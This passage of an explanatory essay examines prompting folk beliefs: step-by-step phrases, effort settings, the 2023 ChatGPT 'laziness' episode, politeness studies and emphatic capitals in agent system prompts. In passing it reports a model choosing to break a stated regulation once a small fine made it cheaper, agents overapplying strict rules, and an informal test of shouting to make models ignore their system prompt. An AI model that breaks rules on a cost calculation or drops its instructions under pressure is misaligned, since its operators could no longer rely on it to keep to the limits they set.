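PaLM 2-L also had no instruction tuning, and Yang and colleagues placed the phrases at the start of its answers, as Kojima and colleagues had. When they tested text-bison, an instruction-tuned model from the same family, it got 56.8% right with no phrase and 64.4% with "Let's think step by step", a gain of about 8 percentage points, compared with 38 for PaLM 2-L. The two models may differ in other ways, but a model that has already learned to answer questions properly should need a prompt to get it started less.

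These details got lost as the advice spread. By December 2023, Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* said that ChatGPT "definitely works better" if told to take a breath. Yang and colleagues had used OpenAI's models to suggest phrases, but not to solve problems with those phrases.

### Thinking as a setting

Reasoning models already think step by step. The second Wharton report, published in 2025, found that telling them to do so adds little to their accuracy and makes them slower to answer.

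Even by default, reasoning models sometimes think more than they need to. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a prompt that makes them skip the explicit thinking stage. Given several attempts at a problem, the models got at least one answer right about as often as with thinking, or more often, and produced far less text. This is more useful to someone who can check the answers, as a programmer can by running tests, than to someone who has one try and no way to tell whether the answer is right.

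Many current models adjust how much they think. In its guide to current Claude models, Anthropic explains that the amount depends on the difficulty of the request and on an effort setting that the user or developer can change. It recommends step-by-step prompting only "as a fallback" when thinking is off, and on several of the newest models nobody can turn it off. Prompt wording has also become less effective at preventing thinking. In Anthropic's tests, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

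The wording of a prompt still has some influence. Anthropic writes that "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a step-by-step plan from the user, because the model's own approach is frequently better. It also recommends asking most models to verify their answers against stated criteria before finishing. But Claude Opus 5 already checks its work, and the same request can make it check too much. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thinks for so long that Anthropic offers a prompt telling it to pick an approach and commit to it. Reusing an old instruction to be thorough may now slow the model down without improving its answers.

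### The winter of 2023

In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. According to CFO Dive, Ethan Mollick wrote in November that his informal testing suggested this might be true of GPT-4. He said the system could still do the work but prompted users to do it themselves. On December 8, the official ChatGPT account posted that the company had heard "all your feedback about GPT4 getting lazier!" OpenAI (2023) added that it hadn't updated the model since November 11 and that the change wasn't intentional.

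One person asked in reply how a model could change if nobody had changed it. Another wondered whether language models get seasonal depression, since they emulate people and about 90% of people live in the northern hemisphere. This became known as the winter break hypothesis. It is possible in principle because chat products commonly put the current date in the system prompt, so the model's input changes every day even when the model doesn't. If people write shorter or less careful text in December, a model could have learned to do the same when it sees a December date.

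Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. He asked for the same machine-learning code 477 times with a system prompt giving the month as May and 477 times with one giving it as December. The answers averaged 4,298 in length for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% less, and a t-test gave a p-value of about 0.0000002. News sites reported the result, and TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* credited Mollick with suggesting that the model had learned the behavior from people.

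Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, then tried to reproduce the result and couldn't. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports his objection that Lynch's test was invalid because the answer lengths weren't normally distributed. A test suited to such data showed no significant difference. The failed replication is stronger evidence against Lynch's result than the objection about normality, because averages of 477 answers are usually close enough to normal for a t-test even when individual lengths aren't.

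Arawjo also argued that the gap was too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. Lynch's p-value and sample size support him, because they imply that answer lengths had a standard deviation of roughly 630, three times the gap between the months. A randomly chosen December answer would be longer than a randomly chosen May answer about 40% of the time. An effect that small can't explain why so many people independently noticed that ChatGPT was leaving work unfinished.

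A more basic problem is that Lynch compared only two prompts. Even a reliable difference between them wouldn't show that winter caused it, since any change to a system prompt can alter the output. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, gave six models the same questions with different dates from 2024 to 2026. Answer length differed between two dates by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model, while overall accuracy typically differed by only about two percentage points. To separate the effect of winter from this variation, Lynch would have needed to test many dates from each season.

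*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) came closer to doing this, although it studied the reliability of benchmarks rather than laziness. The team tested nine models with dates from throughout 2024. Changing the date affected the scores, and on GPQA's science questions the best and worst dates differed by an average of 3.8 points. But on multiple-choice tests, accuracy showed no consistent trend over the year. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, and on a given test some models improved as the year went on while others got worse.

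That check could miss a slump confined to December, but such a slump should make different models do badly on the same dates. Any two models were both above or both below their yearly averages on only 51% of dates, about what chance would produce, so a general winter slump is unlikely. The study can't completely rule out what Lynch reported, though, because its nine models didn't include GPT-4 Turbo and it measured correct answers rather than how much of a task the model completed.

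The November 11 update is a simpler explanation. Users may have needed a few weeks to notice a change and find others who had too. OpenAI said different training runs, even on the same data, can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and tendencies to refuse. It also said such changes may affect only some prompts, which makes them hard to detect.

OpenAI responded by changing the model. *New embedding models and API updates* (OpenAI, 2024), published on January 25, announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", which it defined as not completing a task. In early February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). OpenAI therefore treated laziness as a tendency that training could change.

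### Bugs, savings and a lower default

Some users suspected that companies were making their models worse on purpose. The companies had a financial motive, since models are expensive to run and shorter answers cost less. Louise Matsakis of Semafor pointed out in December 2023 that a lazier chatbot would save OpenAI money, but that isn't evidence that the company deliberately made its chatbot lazier.

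Anthropic faced the same suspicion in the summer of 2025, when users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. In *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, the company confirmed that some answers had got worse but attributed this to bugs. In a later technical account, quoted by Willison (2025), it denied ever reducing quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load".

InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults. The system sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A misconfiguration corrupted some output from Sonnet 4 and two Opus models. A compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between models and platforms, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's internal checks missed the faults at first, and the company identified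 them only after many reports from users.

The users were right that quality had fallen. Only Anthropic can say for certain why, but its explanation is specific, and an attempt to save money would be unlikely to produce garbled characters in the answers.

A later case is less favorable to the company. In the spring of 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse, especially in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

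| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
| April 16 to 20 | New instructions set strict word limits | Performance fell by 3% on one evaluation |

The first change lowered the default effort to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent results much faster. The company explained the change in a message inside the program, and most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

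Anthropic writes in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is defensible if "model" means only the trained system, which hadn't changed. But Claude Code's default settings gave users less thinking than in February, because Anthropic had chosen to reduce it. Someone who said that Claude had stopped trying as hard would have been close to the truth, although the change wasn't secret and Anthropic said it was meant to reduce waiting and help users stay within their usage limits.

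Anthropic also brought back "ultrathink", a Claude Code keyword for requesting extra thinking, to remind users that they could ask for more. The keyword works because the company's engineers built it into the product, though it looks like a magic word from an online forum. A user who sees it work could easily conclude that similar words work everywhere.

### When the model is holding back

Developers themselves have sometimes recommended encouragement. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic offered the sample prompt "Don't hold back. Give it your all." A user could reasonably infer that the model normally holds back.

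The prompt is less strange in context, because Anthropic recommended it for designing web pages, a task with no natural end. A page can always have another animation or a better layout. The company had trained these models to follow instructions more precisely, and warned that customers who wanted them to go "above and beyond" might have to ask. So customers can use the encouragement to tell the model how elaborate the page should be. The guide includes no test results for it, and pairs it with more specific requests, such as asking for animated transitions.

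"It isn't trying" is a fair description when the model could do more with the same request but a setting or tendency prevents it. A low effort setting fits this almost literally, because the model does less work before answering. A tendency to write half of a program and leave the rest to the user, which Mollick described in 2023, also fits. Asking for the whole program is sensible then, since the model can write it and may only need to be told that the user wants all of it.

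The description misleads when the service is faulty, when the problem is too hard for the model, or when the user has misjudged the default length. No prompt can fix a misconfigured server, though the next request may happen to reach a working one. Some of the complaints that Nagpaul collected under the heading of laziness were about answers that were too long. One person asked for three or four sentences at most and got a paragraph of ten.

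Explanations based on winter, boredom or resentment are different because they attribute to the model a reason for doing less. They could still predict its behavior correctly, since a model can reproduce patterns from people's writing. But they need evidence beyond a short answer in December.

A user can often narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If a higher effort setting fixes the problem, the model was thinking too little. If explicitly asking for the complete file fixes it, the model had misjudged how much the user wanted. Both checks need repeating a few times because a single success proves little, as with threats.

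Some of the stranger tricks may work because they also ask for the complete output. One person who replied to OpenAI's post in December 2023 had been telling ChatGPT, "I don't have fingers, write the entire thing i'm asking for", and reported that this fixed the laziness. The claim about fingers sounds like an appeal to sympathy and also tells the model that the user can't fill in any gaps. The request to write the entire thing might have worked without it.

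## Politeness and rudeness toward the model

Many people who write "please" to a chatbot don't expect a better answer. Politeness differs in this way from threats and expert roles, which have little point unless the user hopes they will work. In October 2025, an experiment at Pennsylvania State University found that ChatGPT got slightly more questions right after an insult.

### Who says please, and why

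In June and July 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports that 43% regularly say "please" or "thank you" to AI tools. According to KnowTechie, 18% always do and 17% never do. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share of regularly polite users, at 55.5%, according to Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025). In April, 46% of 3,516 US adults answered yes to YouGov's *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025).

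Some polls give higher figures because they also count occasional politeness. In Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, 67% of British adults who use chatbots or other AI tools say they are "always" or "sometimes" polite. In a 2026 Talker Research poll for the company TripleTen of 2,000 US office workers who use AI, 86% say "please" and "thank you" but only 27% do so every time.

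The Ipsos survey is the most useful source on beliefs because it covers both what people do and what they expect. Only 36% thought that politeness makes a helpful answer more likely. If this 36% and the 67% who are polite are shares of the same group, then nearly half of the polite users, at least, don't hold this belief.

Respondents to the office workers' poll gave both kinds of reason. One thought AI is more likely to respond correctly to words such as "please", even when the prompt is poor. Another said, "I don't want to train myself to be rude even to a robot". A developer quoted in Scientific American was simply carrying over a habit, and wrote that "it's how I would talk to a real person".

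A few users say they are polite in case AI takes over. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* describes a survey in which 82% of polite US users said politeness was the right thing to do, and 18% said they were polite in case of an AI uprising. That 18% is about 12% of all US users surveyed, since a third weren't polite. In the UK, the split was 83% to 17%. Each pair adds up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose between the two reasons. Anyone who was polite out of habit or to get better answers had no suitable option, and some people may have picked the uprising as a joke.

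In Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 39% of 2,000 respondents thought that people's past behavior toward AI would one day be taken into account. That is much more than the 18%, but someone who expects this may still say "thank you" for other reasons.

### What people type

Šekrst and Karlić studied what people typed, rather than what they said about their own manners in surveys, by comparing 1,000 shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. They recorded whether each prompt requested something or was purely social, such as a greeting. They also recorded the grammatical form of the request, whether it named the action the user wanted, and whether it contained a marker of politeness, such as "please", "could you", "hello" or "great work". Two AI models proposed the labels, and the researchers checked and corrected each one. They did not measure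 agreement between independent annotators.

The share of requests with a polite word or phrase fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. If the prompts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 2 to 8 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Requests also became more abrupt over the same period, with sentence fragments, such as "Translation into French", and pasted text with no instruction rising from 8% to 17% of requests.

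Some of the decline in politeness may come from this shortening. "Could you summarize this?" counts as polite, so a user who cuts it to "summary" looks less polite in the data even if their views on manners haven't changed. Requests phrased as questions fell from 83 to 51, while polite requests fell from 158 to 107.

Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users increasingly treat ChatGPT as an instrument and less as a social partner. But familiarity could also make users less polite. People stop saying "please" to a colleague they message all day without deciding that the colleague has no feelings. The mix of users may also have changed, and shared conversations may not resemble private ones. The researchers found the opposite pattern in a preliminary sample from online communities that discuss prompting, so the trend doesn't hold for all users.

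Politeness can also fade within a single session. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues with 1,684 participants, in which politeness declined faster with an AI than with another person. Follow-up messages rose from 54% of the 2023 prompts to 58% of the 2025 ones, which may explain a little of the drop in politeness between those years.

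Šekrst and Karlić also suggest that some of the remaining politeness reflects caution about future AI. Their data can't show this, because the word "please" looks the same whatever the motive.

The prompts seem much less polite than the surveys suggest, but the two kinds of evidence are compatible. Someone who opens each conversation with "please" and then sends nine follow-ups without it can truthfully tell a pollster that they regularly say it, although only one in ten of their messages includes it. People may also exaggerate how polite they are.

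### Two questions out of fifty

Early tests suggested that rudeness lowers accuracy. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. On 5,700 English questions from MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% with the politest prompt and 51.9% with the rudest, which called the model a scumbag. Llama 2 scored 55.1% with the politest prompt, 51.3% with the second-rudest and 28.4% with the rudest, so most of its drop came from one wording. It may often have refused to answer that prompt or responded to the insult. GPT-4, the most capable of the three, scored 75.8% with the politest prompt and 76.5% with the rudest.

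In the Penn State experiment, by contrast, ruder prompts got more accurate answers. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, had ChatGPT's Deep Research feature write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, along with the answers. They prepared each question in five tones and ran the resulting 250 prompts ten times each on ChatGPT-4o. A very polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one began "Hey gofer, figure this out." Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

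Even the rudest prompts included the word "please", because every question came after the same instructions, which included "Please answer this multiple-choice question." The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding an insult to a polite request.

The gap of four percentage points is two questions out of 50. The paper's very small p-values for it come from comparing ten runs of the same 50 questions, so they don't show whether the gap would hold for other questions.

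Suppose, for example, that an insult changes the model's answer to six of the 50 questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The net effect has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 questions (nearly five percentage points). Whatever the shift was, it would appear in every run and look highly significant. If the insult changed the same share of answers on a 570-question test, the standard deviation would be only about 1.4 points. The example is realistic, because Meincke and colleagues found large effects of tone on single questions that mostly cancelled out over their whole test.

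Dobariya and Kumar called their experiments preliminary, noted that they had used few questions and mainly one model, and suggested that more advanced models might ignore tone. They also advised against building hostile interfaces, which could make products less pleasant and accessible and encourage bad manners. Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, reported these limits, but a reader who saw only the first half of the headline would have found only a prompting tip.

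The researchers then repeated the test. For their follow-up, Dobariya and Kumar's *Mind Your Tone* (2026), they ran the same 50 questions again in February 2026 and added 570 questions from MMLU. The table gives ChatGPT-4o's accuracy:

| Tone | 50 questions, 2025 | Same 50 questions, 2026 | 570 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% | 81.0% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% |
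| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% | 81.2% |

Rudeness no longer had a steady advantage. Very polite prompts, which had done significantly worse than neutral ones in 2025, did significantly better in 2026. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime without changing its name, in which case October's advice to insult it would have been outdated by February. On the larger set, all five tones scored within 0.3 points of one another.

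### Different models, different manners

Tone didn't noticeably affect ChatGPT-4o's scores on the larger set, but it did affect those of some other models. On the same 570 questions, GPT-5-nano scored 82.4% with neutral prompts, 80.3% with very polite ones and 78.0% with very rude ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest with neutral prompts, though only by about a point. The smaller Flash Lite scored 73.0% with polite prompts and 67.0% with very rude ones. Its score fell to 60.5%, about ten points below neutral, when the prompt flattered it as the smartest the user had known or as humanity's greatest invention.

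In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), flattery hardly affected ChatGPT-4o's score, which averaged 88.6% with flattering prompts and 88.5% with very polite ones.

Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may switch a model between ways of reasoning, such as a fast mode and a more thorough one, but they call this speculative. They also write that more advanced models seem unaffected by tone, because GPT-5-nano got more than 99% of the original 50 questions right whatever the wording. Its results on the 570 questions suggest that the original 50 were too easy for tone to matter.

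Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested some of Penn State's phrases on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using 1,446 questions in six subjects. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in five, so rudeness may do slight harm. But these comparisons aren't independent, because each very rude score appears in two of them. Four of all 54 comparisons, including those between very polite and neutral prompts, were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. When the researchers combined the subjects into sciences and humanities, no gap between tones reached two percentage points.

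Meincke and colleagues compared the wordings "Please answer" and "I order you to answer". They counted a question as passed if the model got it right in most tries. GPT-4o-mini passed 6.6 percentage points more questions with "Please". GPT-4o passed 4.0 points more with "I order you", though that difference wasn't statistically significant. An instruction on how to format the reply had a larger effect. Without it, the share of questions that the models got right in all 100 tries fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o-mini.

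These studies also differ in what they count as rude. "I order you" is only bossy, "Hey gofer" is condescending, and "scumbag" is abuse that a model might refuse to engage with, so results for one are weak evidence about the others.

### When software rates the answers

Mehta and colleagues tried to measure whether courtesy leads to clearer or fuller explanations, which multiple-choice tests can't show. They used 500 prompts each in English, Hindi and Spanish, and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the start of a conversation, after a polite exchange or after a rude one. This produced 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses. The researchers released the prompts as a collection called PLUM.

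The prompts ranged from a friendly request ("Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?") to a plain command ("Explain quantum entanglement.") to a condescending one ("You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway.").

The ratings all came from software, which gave each response eight scores between 0 and 1, for qualities such as grammar, readability, conciseness and lack of toxic language, and averaged them. None of the eight scores measured factual accuracy, so an explanation with a wrong date could score as well as one with the right date.

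In English, the tone of the prompt had no statistically significant effect. Plain commands had the highest average score, about 0.63, and friendly requests the lowest, about 0.60. But responses scored 0.030 higher, or about 5%, when the earlier conversation was polite than when it was rude. The paper's summary mentions gains of up to 11% from politeness. That figure matches the result for one model, Llama 3, which scored 0.639 after a polite exchange and 0.578 after a rude one.

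Even the 5% may partly reflect how the software scores responses. The researchers report that a rude exchange mainly lowered the scores for clarity and for "context retention", which measures how similar the response is to the earlier messages. If those messages contain insults and the response doesn't, the context retention score could fall even when the response is just as good.

In Hindi, neither the tone of the prompt nor the tone of the earlier conversation significantly affected scores. In Spanish, the tone of the prompt accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Blunt prompts, such as "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it," scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to Spanish speakers' acceptance of direct speech. But the blunt example also ends with a command, while the friendly one is a question,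 so directness may have helped rather than rudeness.

### Manners without a theory

People can keep saying "please" to a model without having decided what kind of thing it is. In the experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues, participants stayed polite for longer when the AI had a humanlike avatar. The avatar may have changed their beliefs about the system, but a simpler explanation is that people use their usual manners when they see a face.

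Users' manners can also change too quickly to reflect a settled view. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a survey by Tidio, a company that sells customer-service chatbots, which found that users are often both polite and rude in the same conversation. This is probably because the chatbot failed at something and then got it right, not because users changed their minds about whether machines have feelings.

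Most people who are polite to chatbots don't seem to think rudeness would hurt the chatbot's feelings. In the Ipsos survey, 64% of Britons disagreed that AI can feel emotion, and about the same share of chatbot users were at least sometimes polite, so the two groups very probably overlap.

Deliberate rudeness can reveal more about a user's beliefs than politeness does. A user who swears after a third wrong answer may only be annoyed. But someone who starts opening routine requests with "Hey gofer" after reading about the Penn State experiment didn't learn that habit from ordinary conversation, and thinks rudeness has at least some chance of improving the answer. The follow-up results give them little reason to continue.

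## Capital letters and absolute words

In prompts, capitalized words like CRITICAL, MUST, ALWAYS and NEVER usually mark a rule that the writer badly wants the model to follow, often because it has already broken it. Someone who changes "don't edit the tests" to "NEVER edit the tests" hasn't explained which files count as tests or why they matter. The change makes sense if the model understood the rule but gave it too little weight. A user who thought the model had misunderstood would have more reason to explain the rule.

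Capitals only add emphasis, but words such as "always" and "every" also change what a rule covers. Even in lower case, "always use the search tool" removes the room for judgment that "use the search tool" leaves.

### Shouting and boasting in coding agents

Companies write this way too. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven coding agents, including their system prompts. Some of the wording is emphatic:

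| Agent | Wording in the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | "NEVER commit changes unless the user explicitly asks you to" |
| OpenCode | "You MUST answer concisely with fewer than 4 lines" |
| Hermes | "NEVER substitute plausible-looking fabricated output" |
| Mistral Vibe (April 2026) | "CRITICAL: Users complain you are too verbose" |

When OpenCode runs on a model from Anthropic or Meta, or on one of OpenAI's Codex models, its prompt begins "You are OpenCode, the best coding agent on the planet". Its default prompt more modestly calls it an interactive tool for software engineering tasks.

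Not all of the agents rely on capital letters and absolute words. Aider relies mostly on examples of the format it wants, and Pi's prompt is just 30 to 40 lines long. Hermes adjusts its emphasis to the model, sending extra instructions that enforce tool use to GPT, Gemini, Grok and several other model families but never to Claude. In code comments, its developers cite failures they saw in particular models. This is a more careful version of the folk belief, since it treats ignoring instructions as a tendency of some models rather than of AI in general.

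Barbaste and colleagues compared the July versions of eight of the agents with copies they had kept from April 2026. By July, Mistral Vibe had dropped its CRITICAL tags. Its new prompt separates instructions that nothing may override from defaults that can change, and ranks seven sources of instructions by priority. This specifies which rule the model should follow when two conflict, which capitals don't do. OpenAI's Codex prompts also changed between model generations. The one for GPT-5.2 forbids unrequested commits, while the one for GPT-5.6 doesn't contain the word "commit".

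The researchers think such rules are disappearing because models have internalized them. That may be true of some rules, but a company can also drop a rule because it wants different behavior. Mistral deleted a "Never Commit" rule in the same period and now teaches the model how to commit, a change it describes in its changelog as loosening a constraint. The study also didn't measure whether any of the wording worked, so it is evidence of what developers thought would help.

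### What capitals do inside a model

The idea that capitals attract a model's attention is partly true. In a language model, attention is a set of numbers that determine how much information the model takes from each of the other words available to it as it processes a given word. The numbers add up to 1, so more attention to one word leaves less for the rest. The term doesn't imply that the model notices anything or considers it important.

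*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) measured how letter case affects attention in 13 models. Nine were text models, including two reasoning models, and four also processed images. The researchers changed only the case of the letters, in 15 patterns. In some, they put the correct answer in capitals wherever it appeared in the prompt, and in others they wrote it in alternating case (lIkE tHiS).

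Both changes drew attention to the marked words in all seven text models that don't reason before answering. In Qwen2.5-7B, capitals raised the share of attention on those words by about 2.1 percentage points and alternating case by about 2.8. But the two had opposite effects on accuracy, as these results from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro show:

| Model | Normal text | Right answer in capitals | Right answer in alternating case |
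|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 44.2% | 20.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.8% | 44.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1% | 40.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 61.1% | 51.1% |

Capitals produced large gains, but the researchers had to know the right answer to capitalize it, so their prompts gave the models a hint. The models weren't simply choosing whatever stood out, since alternating case stood out more and lowered their scores. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the strange spelling of alternating case makes words harder for a model to interpret.

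Capitals made less difference when the model had to find an answer in a passage. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B attended more to the words in capitals but did not give exactly the right answer any more often. On a coding test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 11.9% of the problems with the normal prompt and 17.0% with capitals, but it also solved 17.0% when the whole prompt was in lower case.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 bland sentences and asked it which word had received its primary focus. It named a preselected word 12.6% of the time in normal text, 92.6% when only that word was in capitals, and 10.8% when the entire sentence was. The question encourages naming the word that stands out, so the answers aren't good evidence of what the model was focusing on. But they do suggest that capitals work by contrast, so putting CRITICAL in front of every rule may weaken the effect.

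Capitals seemed to affect attention much less in the two reasoning text models, raising it by less than 0.2 points. The researchers think reasoning filters out the typography, but they measured attention before the models had written any reasoning. These models also gave the marked words very little attention to start with. On one set of science questions, capitals raised their share of attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 0.006 to 0.009, a larger proportional increase than in Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracy results are even less informative. The two models scored 3.7% and 0.3% on MMLU-Pro, well below chance, so they were probably failing to give answers in a usable form.

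The study also emphasized answers rather than instructions like the ones users stress with NEVER. A model can attend closely to an instruction and still not follow it.

### From attention to obedience

Experiments that directly change a model's attention to instructions give the folk belief some support. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) describes a method that lets users mark an instruction and adds attention to it if the model is giving it too little. Models of several sizes followed instructions better with this method. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), a very small Qwen model was told to answer only in French, and extra attention to that instruction raised the share of its answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. A slightly larger version also became much more likely to start talking about the instruction itself.

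So some models do give instructions too little weight. But these researchers changed the model's internal calculations, and typing in capitals may have a much smaller effect, or none.

There seems to be no controlled test of whether capitals make models follow rules more often. The closest is an informal test, *Does SHOUTING at LLMs help?*, which checked whether users could get a model to ignore its system prompt by shouting. Shouting helped by about 2–3% in the better models. This is very weak evidence, because each model had only ten trials and a single changed reply moves its result by ten percentage points. The writer plans to keep using capitals anyway, partly because they help human readers. In Woolf's test of threats, the death threat did better in capitals, but that test was also too small to show whether capitals help.

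Labels may affect models more than typography does. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested whether models obey the instruction that is supposed to take priority. GPT-4o obeyed the right instruction 36.6% of the time when the system prompt explained the priority, and 71.4% of the time when the researchers also explicitly marked the constraint. All six models tested improved with the marking. They were older models, but users who saw similar results at the time had good reason to conclude that marking a rule helps.

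Researchers have tested absolute words more thoroughly. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the standing instructions for 86 programming tasks. It required the agent to put a short comment in every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and counted how often the agent followed it throughout a session:

| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you…" | "Never…" |
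|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The gap between "never" and the direct order was very large for Sonnet 5 but not statistically significant for Opus 5. But the "never" version forbids changing a function *without* the comment, so the model has to work through a double negative to find out what to do. The result is a good reason not to phrase a request for action as a prohibition. It is much weaker evidence about rules such as "never delete the database", where a prohibition is the simplest wording.

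*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) found a smaller difference of the same kind. Across eleven models, answers had the exact length required 40.8% of the time when the rule was phrased with "never", 8.6 percentage points less often than when it was phrased positively.

Firm wording can still help by making clear that something is a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose suppliers for a company. Suppliers with an environmental certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated that a regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten models complied every time and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of cases. When the prompt stated only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%. But this second wording didn't mention certified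 suppliers, so some models may not have known what the regulation required.

Adding a penalty made some models less likely to comply. When a rule used the word "requires", adding a $2,400 fine that was unlikely to be imposed cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. The model could then compare the fine with the savings from breaking the rule.

### The developers' reversal

Developers have started telling customers to tone their prompts down. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. A prompt written to make an older model use a tool more often may make these models use it too often. The company recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". It also advises against "If in doubt, use [tool]", which has the same effect without capitals.

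OpenAI similarly recommends reserving ALWAYS, NEVER, "must" and "only" in GPT-5.5 prompts for rules with no exceptions, such as safety rules and required parts of an output. For matters of judgment, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends describing how the model should decide.

Suppose a software company's system prompt tells its help-desk chatbot to use a search tool "for EVERY question". Out of 100 questions, 40 are about the product and need a search of the help pages. The other 60 are requests such as "Can you make that shorter?" or "What is 15% of 80?", which don't need a search.

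An older model that tends to answer from memory might search for only 20 of the 40 product questions when told simply to use the search tool, and risk making up the other 20 answers. With the emphatic order, it might search for 36 of them and for 9 of the other questions. The company would get 16 more answers based on its help pages, but the model would also run 9 unnecessary searches. The order overstates how often the company wants the model to search, but the model doesn't follow it for most of the questions that need no search.

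A more obedient model searches all 100 times. The 60 unnecessary searches waste time and money, and may bring irrelevant material into the answers. Changing "EVERY" to "every" wouldn't solve this, because the instruction would still cover the arithmetic question. The company needs to write what it meant, which is to search when the answer depends on product details that aren't already in the conversation. OpenAI's sample prompt for searches also specifies when to stop. The model starts with one broad search and searches again only for reasons such as a missing fact or a request for a complete list.

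Excessive obedience can also make a coding agent fail. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four agents with the same file of standing instructions. One line required a safeguard against processing the same request twice and gave payment calls as an example. Another told the agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. One agent added the safeguard in places the task hadn't mentioned, which was a defensible reading of the file, but its pass rate on hidden tests fell by a third. The other three agents' pass rates barely changed.

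Anthropic recommends giving a reason instead of adding emphasis. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A model could infer from this that it should also avoid other unpronounceable symbols. Sonnet 5's results in the table show that a reason doesn't always help. But the reason in that experiment was that an audit system used the comments, which gave the model no further guidance on what to write.

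The developers still sometimes use capitals and absolute words themselves. One of Anthropic's sample prompts, meant to reduce bullet points, contains both "DO NOT" and "NEVER". The company now warns that on Claude Fable 5.1, which already uses less formatting, such a prompt can remove structure the answer needs.

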